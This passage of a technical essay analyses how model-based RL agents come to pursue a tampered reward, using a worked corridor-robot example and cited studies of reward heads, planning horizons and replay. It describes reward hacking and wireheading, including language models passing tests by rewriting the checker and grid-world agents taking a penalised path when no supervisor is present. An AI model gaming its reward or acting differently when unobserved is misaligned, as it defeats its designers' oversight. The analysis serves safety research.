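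Rebalancing gives rare reward classes extra weight in training, which makes the reward predictor less likely to miss a genuine reward. It also makes the predictor more likely to learn from a single false reading if that reading falls in a rare class, because the false reading gets the extra weight too.

A newer head can also err in the other direction. In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), an agent for simulated driving accurately predicted the common rewards near zero but overestimated how often it would receive extreme negative rewards, such as those for collisions. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of modelling rare events from limited data. Overestimating penalties makes a driving agent cautious, but if it overestimated positive rewards, it would be drawn toward them.

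In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) accounts for this asymmetry when choosing a reward predictor for Atari games. He argues that a missed reward is fairly harmless, but a false positive creates a "delusion" that the agent can exploit. He therefore selects the predictor with the highest precision, the share of its predicted rewards that match a reward in the data. This is a sensible safeguard against a predictor that invents rewards, but it does nothing about tampering, because the data themselves contain a reward in cell 3, so predicting a reward there counts as correct.

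Kim's predictor also reduces every reward to its sign, as is common in Atari work. A reading of 10 would become 1, the same as the reward for cleaning. This stops the false reading from counting more than a genuine reward, but it also makes all genuine positive rewards equal.

A reward predictor is least exposed to this accident when it stops learning. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes a robot system that trains one success classifier per task on demonstrations, then freezes it while the robot adapts inside its world model. A false reading during adaptation therefore cannot change the classifier. However, the classifier may still misjudge situations that the demonstrations did not cover, and it cannot learn from correct new rewards.

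### Which feature gets the credit

Several features may be present when an unexpected reward arrives, so it matters which of them the head learns to associate with the reward, as well as how much the prediction changes. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes uses this to consider whether an agent will develop a wireheading drive, a desire for the reward signal itself. The drive can be weak, meaning that the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, or strong, meaning that it wants only reward.

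Byrnes suggests that a simple learning rule might credit the surprise to whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment. Since the reward signal would share that credit with other things, he thinks a weak drive or none is more likely than a strong one.

The reward signal also arrives too late to get much credit if credit goes mainly to features that slightly precede the surprise. In the corridor, the robot is already in cell 3 when the false reading comes, so "being in cell 3" is a better candidate for credit than the signal.

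Byrnes calls another consideration "finders keepers". Once the agent can predict a reward accurately, the prediction error disappears and learning about that reward stops, so the credit stays with the first good predictor. In his example, a child learns that eating candy is rewarding and later finds out that certain brain signals predict the same reward. This does not by itself make the child want those signals. Psychologists call a related effect blocking.

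For example, suppose the head adds up one weight per feature, and two features, "at the far end" and "the channel is giving high readings", are both present from the first accident. Each update divides the error equally between them, and both weights end at 5. If the head has instead already learned a weight of 10 for the far end before the other feature becomes available, no error remains, and the other weight stays at 0.

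This protection works only for rewards that the agent already predicts. Before the accident, the head predicts 0 for cell 3, so the reading of 10 produces the robot's largest prediction error so far, and no earlier predictor blocks the new learning. Once the head has learned the false value, finders keepers protects that value instead. As long as the channel keeps delivering 10, no prediction error corrects it, even if the robot later acquires a good explanation of the fault.

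The robot may return to cell 3 whichever feature got the credit, so it can become a problem without a drive to wirehead. If a second fault appeared elsewhere, a robot that had learned to value high readings might go looking for it, but one that had learned to value cell 3 would have no particular reason to. Byrnes's account is a theoretical argument that draws heavily on ideas about the human brain, and he says he is still confused about some of the details. Designers of an artificial agent can measure what its reward head has learned.

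### Testing the head with one artificial reading

The agent's score is a poor substitute for such a measurement. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the world models of five trained agents and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. Every new policy did far worse in the real game than the original agent. The original Simulus agent scored 20.8 on a scale from −21 to 21, while the new policy scored −11.6. The results show that a strong agent can contain a world model that is unreliable on its own. However, they trained each original agent only once and did not test the reward heads separately.

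A direct test needs a copy of the agent and its replay buffer, kept apart from the real system so that the robot never acts on the result. The designers choose an ordinary transition with a known reward of 0, such as "cell 2, stay, 0, cell 2", and change its reward to 10. They then continue training with the usual settings and record the head's prediction after every update. They should plot it for four groups of states:

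- the altered state;
- its neighbours, one or two steps away;
- states that look similar but may be far away;
- unrelated states, as a control.

A second copy, trained without the change, shows how much the predictions would have drifted anyway.

If the head can distinguish cell 2 from the others, cell 2's curve should climb towards 10 while the rest stay near 0. Correct readings of 0 for "stay in cell 2" in the buffer will keep its curve lower, but the designers can remove them to imitate a first visit. If cells 1, 2 and 3 look alike, their curves should rise together and level off at a fraction of 10. If only the neighbours' curves rise, that suggests smoothing or similar processing has spread the reading over time.

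If no curve moves, the designers can add copies of the altered transition until a curve moves, which shows roughly how many false readings it takes to change the head's predictions. They should then repeat the test with a realistic rare reward in place of the 10. If the head doesn't learn from either, it is poor at learning rewards in general, and any later improvement in its accuracy may also make it learn from accidents.

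The test should include imagined states as well as recorded ones, because the planner relies on the imagined ones. In *Dreamer-SAC*, the reward prediction error grew as imagined trajectories became longer. The designers can start the world model in cell 0, have it imagine three moves to the right, and plot the reward the head predicts for each imagined cell. If the prediction is low for the recorded cell 3 but high for the imagined one, the planner will still use an inflated reward.

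## How planning turns the prediction into pursuit

Once retraining has raised the reward head's prediction for cell 3, the robot in cell 0 compares two plans. It can keep cleaning for a reward of 1 per step, or give up three steps of cleaning to reach cell 3, where the head predicts a reward of $\hat{r}$ per step.

Cleaning forever is worth 20. Walking to cell 3 and staying there is worth 0.95³ × 20 × $\hat{r}$, or about 17.1$\hat{r}$. Walking is therefore worth more once $\hat{r}$ exceeds 1/0.95³, or about 1.17. The head needs to learn less than an eighth of the false reward of 10 for the robot to leave.

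Under squared error, the second training pass over the false reading raises the prediction from 1.0 to 1.9 and changes the plan. The same change takes 12 passes with the L1 loss and 14 with the two-bin classifier described earlier. If the head cannot distinguish between eight states, including cell 3, its prediction settles at 1.25 and the robot still leaves. With nine such states, the prediction settles at 1.11 and the robot stays at work.

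### How far ahead the planner looks

These figures assume that the planner counts rewards forever. If it counts only the next $H$ steps and ignores everything after them, the robot leaves when

$$\hat{r} > \frac{1 - \gamma^H}{\gamma^3 - \gamma^H},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

| Steps the planner counts | Predicted reward at which the robot leaves | Training passes needed |
|---|---|---|
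| 3 | never | never |
| 4 | 4.33 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.71 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 15 | 1.36 | 2 |
| unlimited | 1.17 | 2 |

A robot that looks only three steps ahead never leaves, however large the predicted reward, because it takes three steps to arrive and gets the first false reading on the fourth. With a horizon of 15 steps, the number DreamerV2 imagines, the threshold is close to that for an unlimited horizon.

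For a tampered state $k$ steps away, $k$ replaces the 3 in the formula. Distance protects the robot only if the discount factor is low. At 0.95, the predicted reward at a state 100 steps away has to be about 169 times the reward for cleaning before the robot will pursue it, even with unlimited lookahead. At 0.99, it has to be only 2.7 times the reward for cleaning. Designers who raise the discount factor to help an agent with long tasks give up most of this protection.

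The threshold also depends on where the robot is. Right after the accident it is already in cell 3, so it can stay there without making the full walk. With unlimited lookahead, the threshold is 1.17 in cell 0, 1.05 in cell 1, 0.95 in cell 2 and 0.90 in cell 3. A single training pass brings the prediction to 1.0. After that pass, a robot in cell 0 will keep cleaning, but a robot still in cell 3 will stay there and collect more readings of 10. An online update during the accident is therefore riskier than the same update after someone has put the robot back at its starting point.

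### What a value function does to a short horizon

Few modern agents ignore everything beyond their horizon. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on flying quadrotors, explains that DreamerV3 blends predicted rewards with learned value estimates to reduce the error from cutting imagination short. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the formula for the return that such agents use:

$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat{r}_t + \gamma \left( (1 - \lambda) V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda} \right)$$

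Here $z_{t+1}$ is the next imagined state, $V$ is the value function, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to the value estimate for the next state versus the return computed further along the imagined trajectory. At the last imagined step, the value estimate alone is used in place of all later rewards.

Suppose the three-step planner adds such a value estimate for the cell where its plan ends. Three steps of cleaning plus the discounted value of cell 0 still add up to 20. The walk earns nothing on the way and ends in cell 3, so its score is 0.95³ times the value of cell 3. The robot therefore leaves once the estimated value of cell 3 exceeds 23.3.

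Before the accident, the value of cell 3 is 17.1, because the best plan from there is to walk back and clean. A value function that learns from observed rewards is then trained on the transition "cell 3, stay, 10, cell 3", whose target is 10 + 0.95 × 17.1, or 26.3. With a step size of 0.1, seven passes over this one transition raise the value above 23.3, and the planner now leaves, which it would never have done before the accident.

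No step of this three-step plan begins in cell 3, so the reward head's prediction for that cell isn't included in the score. The robot would go there even if the head still predicted 0. This can happen in TD-MPC2, but in DreamerV2 the reward head has to learn the false reward before the value function can. But once the value function reflects the head's predictions, the threshold is 1.17 again, as it would be if the planner looked ahead forever.

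### Errors that a visit corrects and errors that it confirms

A planner searches for plans with high predicted reward, and some of those predictions are wrong. *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, an essay on agents that learn what to value, describes the planner as in effect an adversary of the reward model, because it pushes the model away from familiar situations and towards ones where the model wrongly predicts high reward.

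An agent that keeps learning often corrects this sort of mistake. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, points out that an agent tends to discover errors quickly when its model is too optimistic. The agent pursues the predicted reward, doesn't receive it, and updates the model.

Suppose the reward channel in the corridor works properly, but the head generalizes badly and predicts 10 for cell 3. The robot walks there and reads 0. If it trains once per step on the newest reading, its prediction falls below 0.90 after 23 readings and it goes back to cleaning, having wasted about 30 steps.

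With the fault in place, the same walk has the opposite effect. The robot sets out with a predicted reward of 1.9, reads 10, and raises its prediction. Judged only by the agent's own data, the planner was right to go, because the reward was larger than predicted.

The agent normally detects errors in the reward head by acting on its predictions and comparing them with the observed rewards. A tampered state differs mainly in that the observed rewards are corrupted, so acting on the mistaken prediction produces more evidence for it rather than against it.

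The amount of false data also changes abruptly. While the robot is cleaning with ε = 0.1, it has its first accident after about 58,000 steps on average. Once the planner prefers cell 3, the robot spends about 97% of its steps there, leaving only when a random action moves it out. If the head pools cell 3 with look-alike states, accidents are the only source of false readings until those readings make up 11.7% of the pooled samples. Above that share, following the plan also adds them.

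More exploration doesn't help, because the robot isn't missing any information about its task. The head still correctly predicts a reward of 1 for cleaning, but the planner can reach a higher predicted reward by tampering.

Repairing the channel helps because new readings can then correct the false prediction. The next visits return 0, so the prediction starts to fall, although old readings of 10 in the replay buffer slow this down.

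Even ordinary corrections can take a while. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* reports an experiment in which planning agents learned a short path through a maze. After 1,000 steps, that path was closed and a longer one opened. Two of the agents needed about 800 steps to find the new path. A third collected almost no more reward in the remaining 2,000 steps.

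Pessimistic errors can last indefinitely. In a second maze, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and two of the three agents never found it. Their models contained no shortcut, so their plans never took them near it. A safeguard that pushes reward predictions too low can cause the same problem. If the head wrongly predicts little reward for a useful state, the planner avoids that state and the agent never collects the data that would correct the prediction.

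An agent cannot correct an error by visiting if it has no other reading to compare with. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent whose reward came from a vision-language model that judged from images whether the agent had completed an assembly task. The model often signaled success too early. Training raised the reward from the model, but the agent never completed the task. This is gaming rather than tampering, because nothing interfered with the channel, but the agent's data confirmed the error in the same way.

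### When the world model is wrong

So far the robot's world model has predicted every move correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers the reverse case, with a correct reward function and an imperfect world model. It calls two world models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A planner using the wrong model could then choose the policy that is worse in reality.

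The paper proves that this is close to unavoidable. Suppose the available policies include some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. Then any two world models that rank policies differently are exploitable within that set, provided neither model assigns every policy the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, doesn't prevent this. For a finite set of policies, certain conditions guarantee that two different reward functions will produce the same ranking, but those conditions don't guarantee such a pair of world models.

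The same theorem implies that, on a set of policies this rich, an observed reward that isn't equivalent to the intended reward always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The theorem doesn't establish whether a given planner will find that pair, or how harmful the mistake would be.

To deal with cost, the paper derives a safe horizon. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the world model's next-state probabilities for any state and action, measured as total variation distance, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two models never disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction as long as

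$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

(This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the exploration rate.) The left side is the effective horizon, which is 20 for the corridor robot. If the robot's world model were off by at most 1%, the formula would rule out only disagreements larger than 3.2, when no policy can be worth more than 20. With an error of 0.1%, the limit is 0.37. These limits grow in proportion to the range of rewards, so once the channel can deliver 10, a 1% error allows disagreements of up to 32, which is more than the value of cleaning forever.

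However, the bound doesn't protect against a tampered state. Even with a perfect world model, where $\delta$ is 0 and the safe horizon is unlimited, the robot still walks to cell 3 because the mistake is in the reward. A better world model only makes the robot reach cell 3 more reliably. The usual remedy for errors in the world model is more experience in the affected region, but more experience in cell 3 entrenches the false reward.

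A poor world model can delay the problem. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's learned model can become less accurate for behaviour that differs from what it was trained on. When the search ran without MuZero's learned policy, which normally guides it towards familiar actions, planning worked to some degree in Cart Pole, a simple balancing task, but failed completely in Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. An agent that has reached a tampered state only once, by a strange detour, may therefore be unable to plan a way back.

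*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that MuZero uses search both to choose actions and to produce the targets that train its policy. If a few searches favour the tampered state, the policy learns to favour it too and guides later searches towards it. Each time the agent reaches that state, the world model also gets another example of the route.

### How one reward reaches distant starting states

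Dyna, which Sutton introduced in 1990, is the classic illustration of how planning spreads a reward. After every real step, a Dyna agent takes several imagined steps in its learned model, applying the same learning rule to real and imagined steps alike.

The textbook chapter tests a version called Dyna-Q in a maze with 47 open positions. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the discount factor, exploration rate and step size are 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1, as in the corridor. In the first episode every agent wandered for about 1,700 steps before it happened upon the goal. After that they differed greatly:

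| Imagined steps per real step | Episodes until close to the best path |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 25 |
| 5 | about 5 |
| 50 | about 3 |

Without planning, the agent learned only the last move before the goal from its first success, and one more move from each further episode. With 50 imagined steps, the agent had worked out good moves for much of the maze by the middle of its second episode, when it had received the reward only once and was still wandering near the start.

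An accident spreads in the same way. A corridor robot without planning or replay would learn from its first accident only that cell 3 is valuable. It would have to step from cell 2 into cell 3 again to learn that cell 2 is valuable, and so on back to cell 0. A planning robot already knows what "go right" does in each cell, so it can immediately combine that knowledge with the new reward. If the head has learned the full 10, the values settle at 200 for cell 3, 190 for cell 2, 180.5 for cell 1 and 171.5 for cell 0, while cleaning is still worth 20.

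Planning therefore lets the robot return to cell 3 without a second accident and without repeating its original route. If someone later puts the robot in a side room that opens onto cell 1, and the robot learns where the door leads, it can plan a path to cell 3 that it has never taken. Replaying stored transitions can also help a model-free agent return without another accident, but only along moves it has already made.

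### Byrnes on "a few hits"

Byrnes makes a stronger claim in *Reward button alignment*, where he imagines connecting an advanced agent's reward function to a physical button and pressing it when the agent does something useful. He thinks only a few presses would make the agent want button presses. He still calls the plan terrible, because a capable agent would eventually seize the button.

He argues that reinforcement learning does not always need enormous numbers of repetitions, although AlphaZero does. A person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan a return visit, booking a table and working out which bus to take during roadworks. The person learned from the reward that the meal was worth having, and used general knowledge to plan how to get another.

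He attaches several conditions:

- The agent already understands the world well before the first press.
- It actually receives the reward. Hearing that the button exists is not enough.
- It can see the button being pressed, so that a clear and reliable cue comes immediately before the reward.
- Other rewards, such as one for curiosity, are much weaker or switched off.

The corridor robot meets all four conditions. It knows how its moves work, it has received the false reward, its cell number is a perfect cue for that reward, and cleaning gives only a tenth as much. Real accidents will often fail the third condition. If a loose cable inflates the reward at moments that look like any other, the agent has nothing definite to pursue. Byrnes suggests hiding the button as one possible change to the plan, so that the agent associates the reward with its own action instead, though he still considers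 the result unsafe.

He is writing about "brain-like" agents, and his evidence is mostly comparisons with people and animals. Current reward heads can learn much more slowly, as DreamerV3's missed rewards showed. His argument is more convincing about what happens after the head has learned, when the agent's skill at reaching the reward depends on its world model and planner rather than on how often it has received the reward.

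One commenter doubts that the motive would last, because people addicted to drugs often want to stop wanting them. Byrnes replies that those people have many other drives competing with the drug, and that his setup removes those drives. A working robot would normally keep its other rewards, so the objection applies more strongly to it. But the objection also assumes an agent that can form preferences about its own motives, and the corridor robot's planner only adds up predicted rewards.

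Byrnes's account also depends on the agent continuing to learn. *My AGI Threat Model*, an essay that gives the background to this account, assumes that the world model, value function and planner all keep updating after deployment, and regards this as unavoidable. The assumption doesn't hold for some current agents, such as Dreamer 4, which has no online update.

### Agents that hack rewards without planning

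A rare exploit can take over an agent's behaviour even without planning. Experiments with the model-free learners DDQN and TD3 already showed this on a small scale, and there is now much more data from language models.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 training runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems. The runs covered 33 combinations of model, problem order, learning rate and other settings. In 305 runs, the model could write its own version of the function that tested its answer, and so pass without solving the problem. In the other 20, it could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing earned another 3, whether the model solved the problem or used the loophole.

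The training method, GRPO, is a policy-gradient method. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare hack when every other answer fails. If one answer out of 16 passes by hacking and the other 15 compile but fail, the hack scores about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If eight of the other answers solve the problem honestly, the hack and the honest answers each score only about 0.9 standard deviations above the average, so training reinforces them equally.

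Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. They found that models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Some models with a higher initial rate took much longer, and some that rarely hacked at first discovered the exploit and amplified it quickly.

The number of answers per problem also affected the timing, because a rare hack is more likely to turn up and be reinforced in a larger group. If one answer in 1,000 is a hack, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Starting with easy problems led to earlier onset than many other orders, perhaps because it left the hard problems together at the end, where few honest solutions competed with the hacks. The learning rate also changed the course of training, and repeated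 runs with identical settings reached onset at different times.

Reinforcing a hack on one problem could also make hacks more likely on others. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of this spread, fitted it to ten runs of a smaller model, and used it to predict when hacking would begin in a larger one. The simulator's typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs with the target settings. When they used the simulator to choose the order of problems, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders.

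The accident rate before training is, by itself, a poor predictor of a planning agent's later behavior. What the agent learns from each accident matters at least as much. The numbers don't carry over to planning agents, because these models had no reward head or planner and the loophole was available on every problem.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports another case without an explicit planner. The models moved through text versions of small grid worlds. In one, the shortest path crossed a tile that carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. The models settled on this path as soon as the supervisor was absent and never discovered the safe route. This happened with both a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes the failure to the models' competence, since they could read the map and head straight for the nearest reward,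 and so explored very little else.

### What a planner adds, and where it may help

A policy-gradient learner has to perform a hack before training can reinforce it, and each update usually shifts its behaviour only a little. A planner that searches at every decision can switch all at once. In the corridor, it cleans at every opportunity while the prediction is 1.16 and leaves for good at 1.18. Someone monitoring the robot's behaviour for gradual change would get no warning unless they also recorded the reward head's predictions. Dreamer changes more smoothly because it acts from a policy that it trains in imagination, but it can do much of that training without further visits to cell 3. This fits Turner's suspicion that how much an agent searches while it acts matters most.

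But planning doesn't always make tampering worse. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents in a simulated grid world a bonus for relieving three artificial "needs" that grew over time. The agents also had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In some runs, they could take an extra action that reset all the needs to zero, which tampers with the input to the reward. The total bonus in an episode could never exceed 0.75, and solving the task always allowed a higher total reward.

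The agents learned with PPO, a common policy-gradient method that doesn't plan. They solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the tampering action, but in only 2 of 80 when it was available. Most of the agents that could tamper kept acting almost randomly rather than tampering single-mindedly.

Metoyer also computed the best possible behaviour on a smaller grid, using exact planning with the true rewards and rules. That planner tampered once or twice and then went to the goal, because it could calculate that the bonus was limited and pressing more would gain nothing.

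The same thing happens in the corridor if cell 3 gives its reward of 10 only once and the reward head can detect whether it has already done so. The round trip takes six steps that the robot could have spent cleaning, worth 5.3, and yields a discounted 8.6, so the robot makes one trip and cleans from then on. The detour becomes a permanent change of goal when the fault can give reward on every step, so designers should find out whether a suspected fault can repeat before they judge how serious it is.

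Nobody seems to have directly tested the whole sequence in a modern planning agent. Four non-exhaustive searches of recent preprints found no experiment in which a Dreamer-type or MuZero-type agent came upon a tampered state by accident, retrained its reward head on the reading and then planned to return. The reasons to expect this sequence come from how these agents work, from small examples like the corridor, and from experiments with agents that don't plan.

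This account would not be hard to test. Researchers could train a Dreamer-type agent in a small environment with a known fault, and record the first accidental tampering, the reward head's prediction after every update, and the first deliberate return. A second agent should start with the same inflated prediction, but in an environment where the fault has been repaired. If this account is right, both agents will go to the tampered state, but only the second will leave it.

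## How replay settings strengthen or weaken the accident

If the reward head is trained with squared error and can tell cell 3 from the other cells, two training passes over the false reading change the robot's plan. The replay settings determine how likely those two passes are and how soon they happen.

### How often training draws one transition

A first-in, first-out buffer holds the latest $N$ transitions and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives, so each transition stays for $N$ environment steps. Suppose the agent makes $u$ gradient steps per environment step, each on a batch of $B$ transitions chosen uniformly at random. While a transition is in the buffer, the agent makes $uN$ gradient steps, and each of them draws it $B/N$ times on average. The expected number of replays is therefore

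$$uN \times \frac{B}{N} = uB.$$

Buffer size does not change the average number of times the transition is replayed, because a larger buffer keeps it longer but draws it less often. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) likewise notes that enlarging the buffer does not change the replay ratio, the amount of training per environment step.

In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) describe a typical Atari agent that trains on a batch of 32 transitions after every four new ones, so each transition is replayed 32/4 = 8 times on average. The number of replays roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that a transition is replayed fewer than two times is about $9e^{-8}$, or 0.3%.

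A buffer of 100,000 transitions therefore delays the change of plan but rarely prevents it. Training samples the accident once every 12,500 steps on average, so the second pass comes after about 25,000 steps. It comes after about 2,500 steps with a buffer of 10,000 transitions, and after about 250,000 steps with a buffer of a million.

This limit helps more with slower losses, which need more passes to change the plan. The L1 loss needs 12 passes, and a single accident gets at least that many only 11% of the time. The two-bin classifier needs 14, and a single accident gets that many 3% of the time. However, no other transition lowers the prediction for cell 3 between accidents, so passes from separate accidents add up. After two accidents, the chance of at least 12 passes in total is 87%.

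The calculation assumes a full buffer. If the robot first fills an empty one with 1,000 random steps, it spends about a quarter of them in cell 3, and the first batch of 32 will contain about eight false readings.

Dreamer trains much more per step. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the first paper on DreamerV3, gives an example with a replay ratio of 32, so the agent trains on each of its steps 32 times on average. Each batch also takes the newest trajectories first and fills the rest from the replay buffer, so the agent first trains on an accident soon after it happens.

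Training less often reduces the risk from one accident. With one batch of 32 every 64 steps, the expected number of replays is 0.5, and the chance of two or more is 9%. But the agent also learns genuine rewards 16 times more slowly. Shrinking the buffer doesn't reduce the number of replays, and it can hurt performance. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) compared buffers of 500 to 250,000 transitions, and the smallest ones performed worst.

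### Prioritised replay

Uniform sampling spends much of its training on transitions that the agent already predicts well. Prioritised replay instead draws transition $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p_i$ is the transition's priority and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly priorities matter. At $\alpha = 0$, sampling is uniform. Schaul and colleagues use the size of the value function's temporal-difference error as the priority, plus a small constant so that no transition becomes impossible to draw. With $\alpha = 0.6$, this raised the median score of a strong Atari agent from 111% to 128% of the human level.

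The same rule works with the reward head's prediction error. In the corridor, the accident has an error of about 10 on either measure. If the usual error is 0.1, the accident's error is 100 times as large, so training is about 16 times (100^0.6) as likely to draw it as an ordinary transition.

Schaul and colleagues also tested priorities based on rank, where the transition with the largest error has priority 1, the next has 1/2, and so on. They expected this version to be more robust because the size of an outlier doesn't affect it. It doesn't protect against the accident, because the accidental transition has the largest error and still ranks first. With their exponent of 0.7 and a buffer of 100,000, training would draw that transition about 970 times as often as under uniform sampling, so it would appear in nearly one batch in three.

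### What importance weights undo

Drawing some transitions more often changes the average that the network learns. To correct for this, prioritised replay multiplies each update by an importance weight proportional to $(1/P(i))^{\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, a transition sampled 16 times as often gets updates one sixteenth as large, so its average effect on the prediction is the same as under uniform sampling. Schaul and colleagues start at $\beta = 0.4$ and raise it to 1 only by the end of training, so the correction is partial for most of a run.

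Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, work out what a partial correction leaves in place. Prioritised replay with squared error has the same expected gradient, up to a scale factor, as uniform replay with the loss

$$|\delta|^{\,2 + \alpha - \alpha\beta},$$

where $\delta$ is the error. Minimizing a squared error gives the mean of the readings, while a higher power moves the answer towards outliers. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the power is 2.6 without weights, 2.36 at $\beta = 0.4$ and 2 at $\beta = 1$.

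This matters most when the head makes the same prediction for cell 3 as for ordinary states. With 20 such states, the shared prediction settles at 0.5 under uniform sampling. Under prioritised sampling without weights, it settles at 1.37, which is high enough to make the robot leave. The table shows both effects for a buffer of 100,000.

| Sampling | Size of each update from the accident | Steps until the robot leaves, if the head can identify cell 3 | Most look-alike states, including cell 3, at which it still leaves |
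|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 25,000 | 8 |
| Prioritised, no weights | 1 | 1,600 | 26 |
| Prioritised, β = 0.4 | 0.33 | 3,300 | 16 |
| Prioritised, β = 1 | 0.06 | 16,000 | 8 |

Even full weights don't restore the delay of uniform sampling. One uniform replay leaves the prediction at 1.0, just short of the threshold of 1.17, so the robot has to wait for another whole replay. With full weights, the prediction crosses the threshold through many small updates, without that wait.

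Prioritised sampling also makes robust losses less robust. If cell 3 looks the same as two ordinary states, the prediction settles at 0 with an L1 loss and uniform sampling. With prioritised sampling and no importance-sampling weights, the L1 loss acts like a loss with power 1.6, according to Fujimoto and colleagues' formula, and the prediction settles at 2.4.

### Newer ways of setting priorities

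A large error can come from random noise, which no amount of training will remove. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, therefore separate epistemic uncertainty, which more learning can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it cannot. Their priority is

$$p_i = \tfrac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{A}}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the estimated noise variance and $\mathcal{E}$ combines the squared distance from the target with the disagreement among several copies of the predictor. In a test with five options that had the same average reward but different amounts of noise, ordinary priorities oversampled the noisy options and the new ones favoured the stable ones. The method also beat ordinary prioritised replay on the median score across 57 Atari games.

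The new priority would help with a loose cable that inflates the reward at random, since training would stop replaying unpredictable readings so often. But the fault in cell 3 gives 10 every time, so the method counts it as learnable. If we ignore disagreement and keep $\alpha$ at 0.6, training would be about 5 times likelier to draw the accident than an ordinary transition when the noise variance is 0.01, and about 40 times likelier when it is 1. The new priority can therefore favor the accident less or more than the old factor of 16 did.

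*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses old data. Language models change so quickly during training that a priority from a few hundred updates ago may no longer be useful. The method multiplies each priority by $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the transition's age in gradient steps and $\tau$ is usually 500. On a question-answering task with web-style search, the success rate was 0.51 without replay, 0.34 with ordinary prioritised replay and 0.74 with the age discount.

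For the corridor robot, an age discount would make the accident's replays happen earlier but wouldn't reduce their number. All transitions age alike, so one with an ordinary priority still gets eight replays, most of them within a few thousand steps. Ma and colleagues' experiments also use the size of the reward as the basic priority. With that priority, a reading of 10 gets about four times as many replays as a cleaning reward of 1, and its second replay comes after only about 200 steps. The discount is more useful after someone repairs the fault, because the old false readings soon lose their influence. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) uses a simpler rule with a similar effect, removing data once it reaches a maximum age.

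*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) describes one of two methods that prioritise replay in Dreamer. It favours experiences that the agent has trained on least or models worst. A new accident meets both criteria, but its priority falls as the agent trains on it repeatedly.

*DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, Pasero and colleagues, 2025) includes a trajectory's total reward in its priority, and this part doesn't fade. A single accident hardly changes the total. Cleaning for 64 steps earns 64, and the same stretch with one brief trip to cell 3 earns 68. Standing in cell 3 for 64 steps, however, earns 640. This rule would therefore do little to start the agent pursuing cell 3 but would strongly reinforce the pursuit once it began. In the paper's experiments, which used two random seeds, the rule lowered the reward head's loss, but as before, a low loss would not show whether the rewards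 were genuine.

### When the agent forgets

Once the accident leaves the buffer, training no longer reinforces the inflated prediction. If the head keeps a separate number for cell 3, nothing else changes it, so the prediction stays where it was (5.7 after eight passes). In a neural network, continued training on other states may pull the prediction back down.

This kind of forgetting is common. In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022), agents learned to cross an obstacle course and then lost the skill with further training. This happened with both uniform and prioritised first-in, first-out buffers. The paper suggests that as the agents got better at avoiding nearby spikes, successful routes filled their buffers and the agents lost their earlier estimates for the spikes. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) found that prioritised replay can worsen such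 interference by shifting training from one part of a game to another.

*Trial without Error* (2017) shows the same problem with penalties. After an agent mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action it had learned to avoid kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent that can forget a large penalty can presumably also forget a large false reward.

But forgetting is too slow to protect the corridor robot. Even while it is cleaning, it has a new accident about every 58,000 steps, so a buffer of 100,000 contains at least one about 82% of the time. A buffer of 10,000 contains one only 16% of the time, but with a buffer that small, the first accident gets its two passes within about 2,500 steps. The robot has usually tampered again by the time that transition leaves the buffer.

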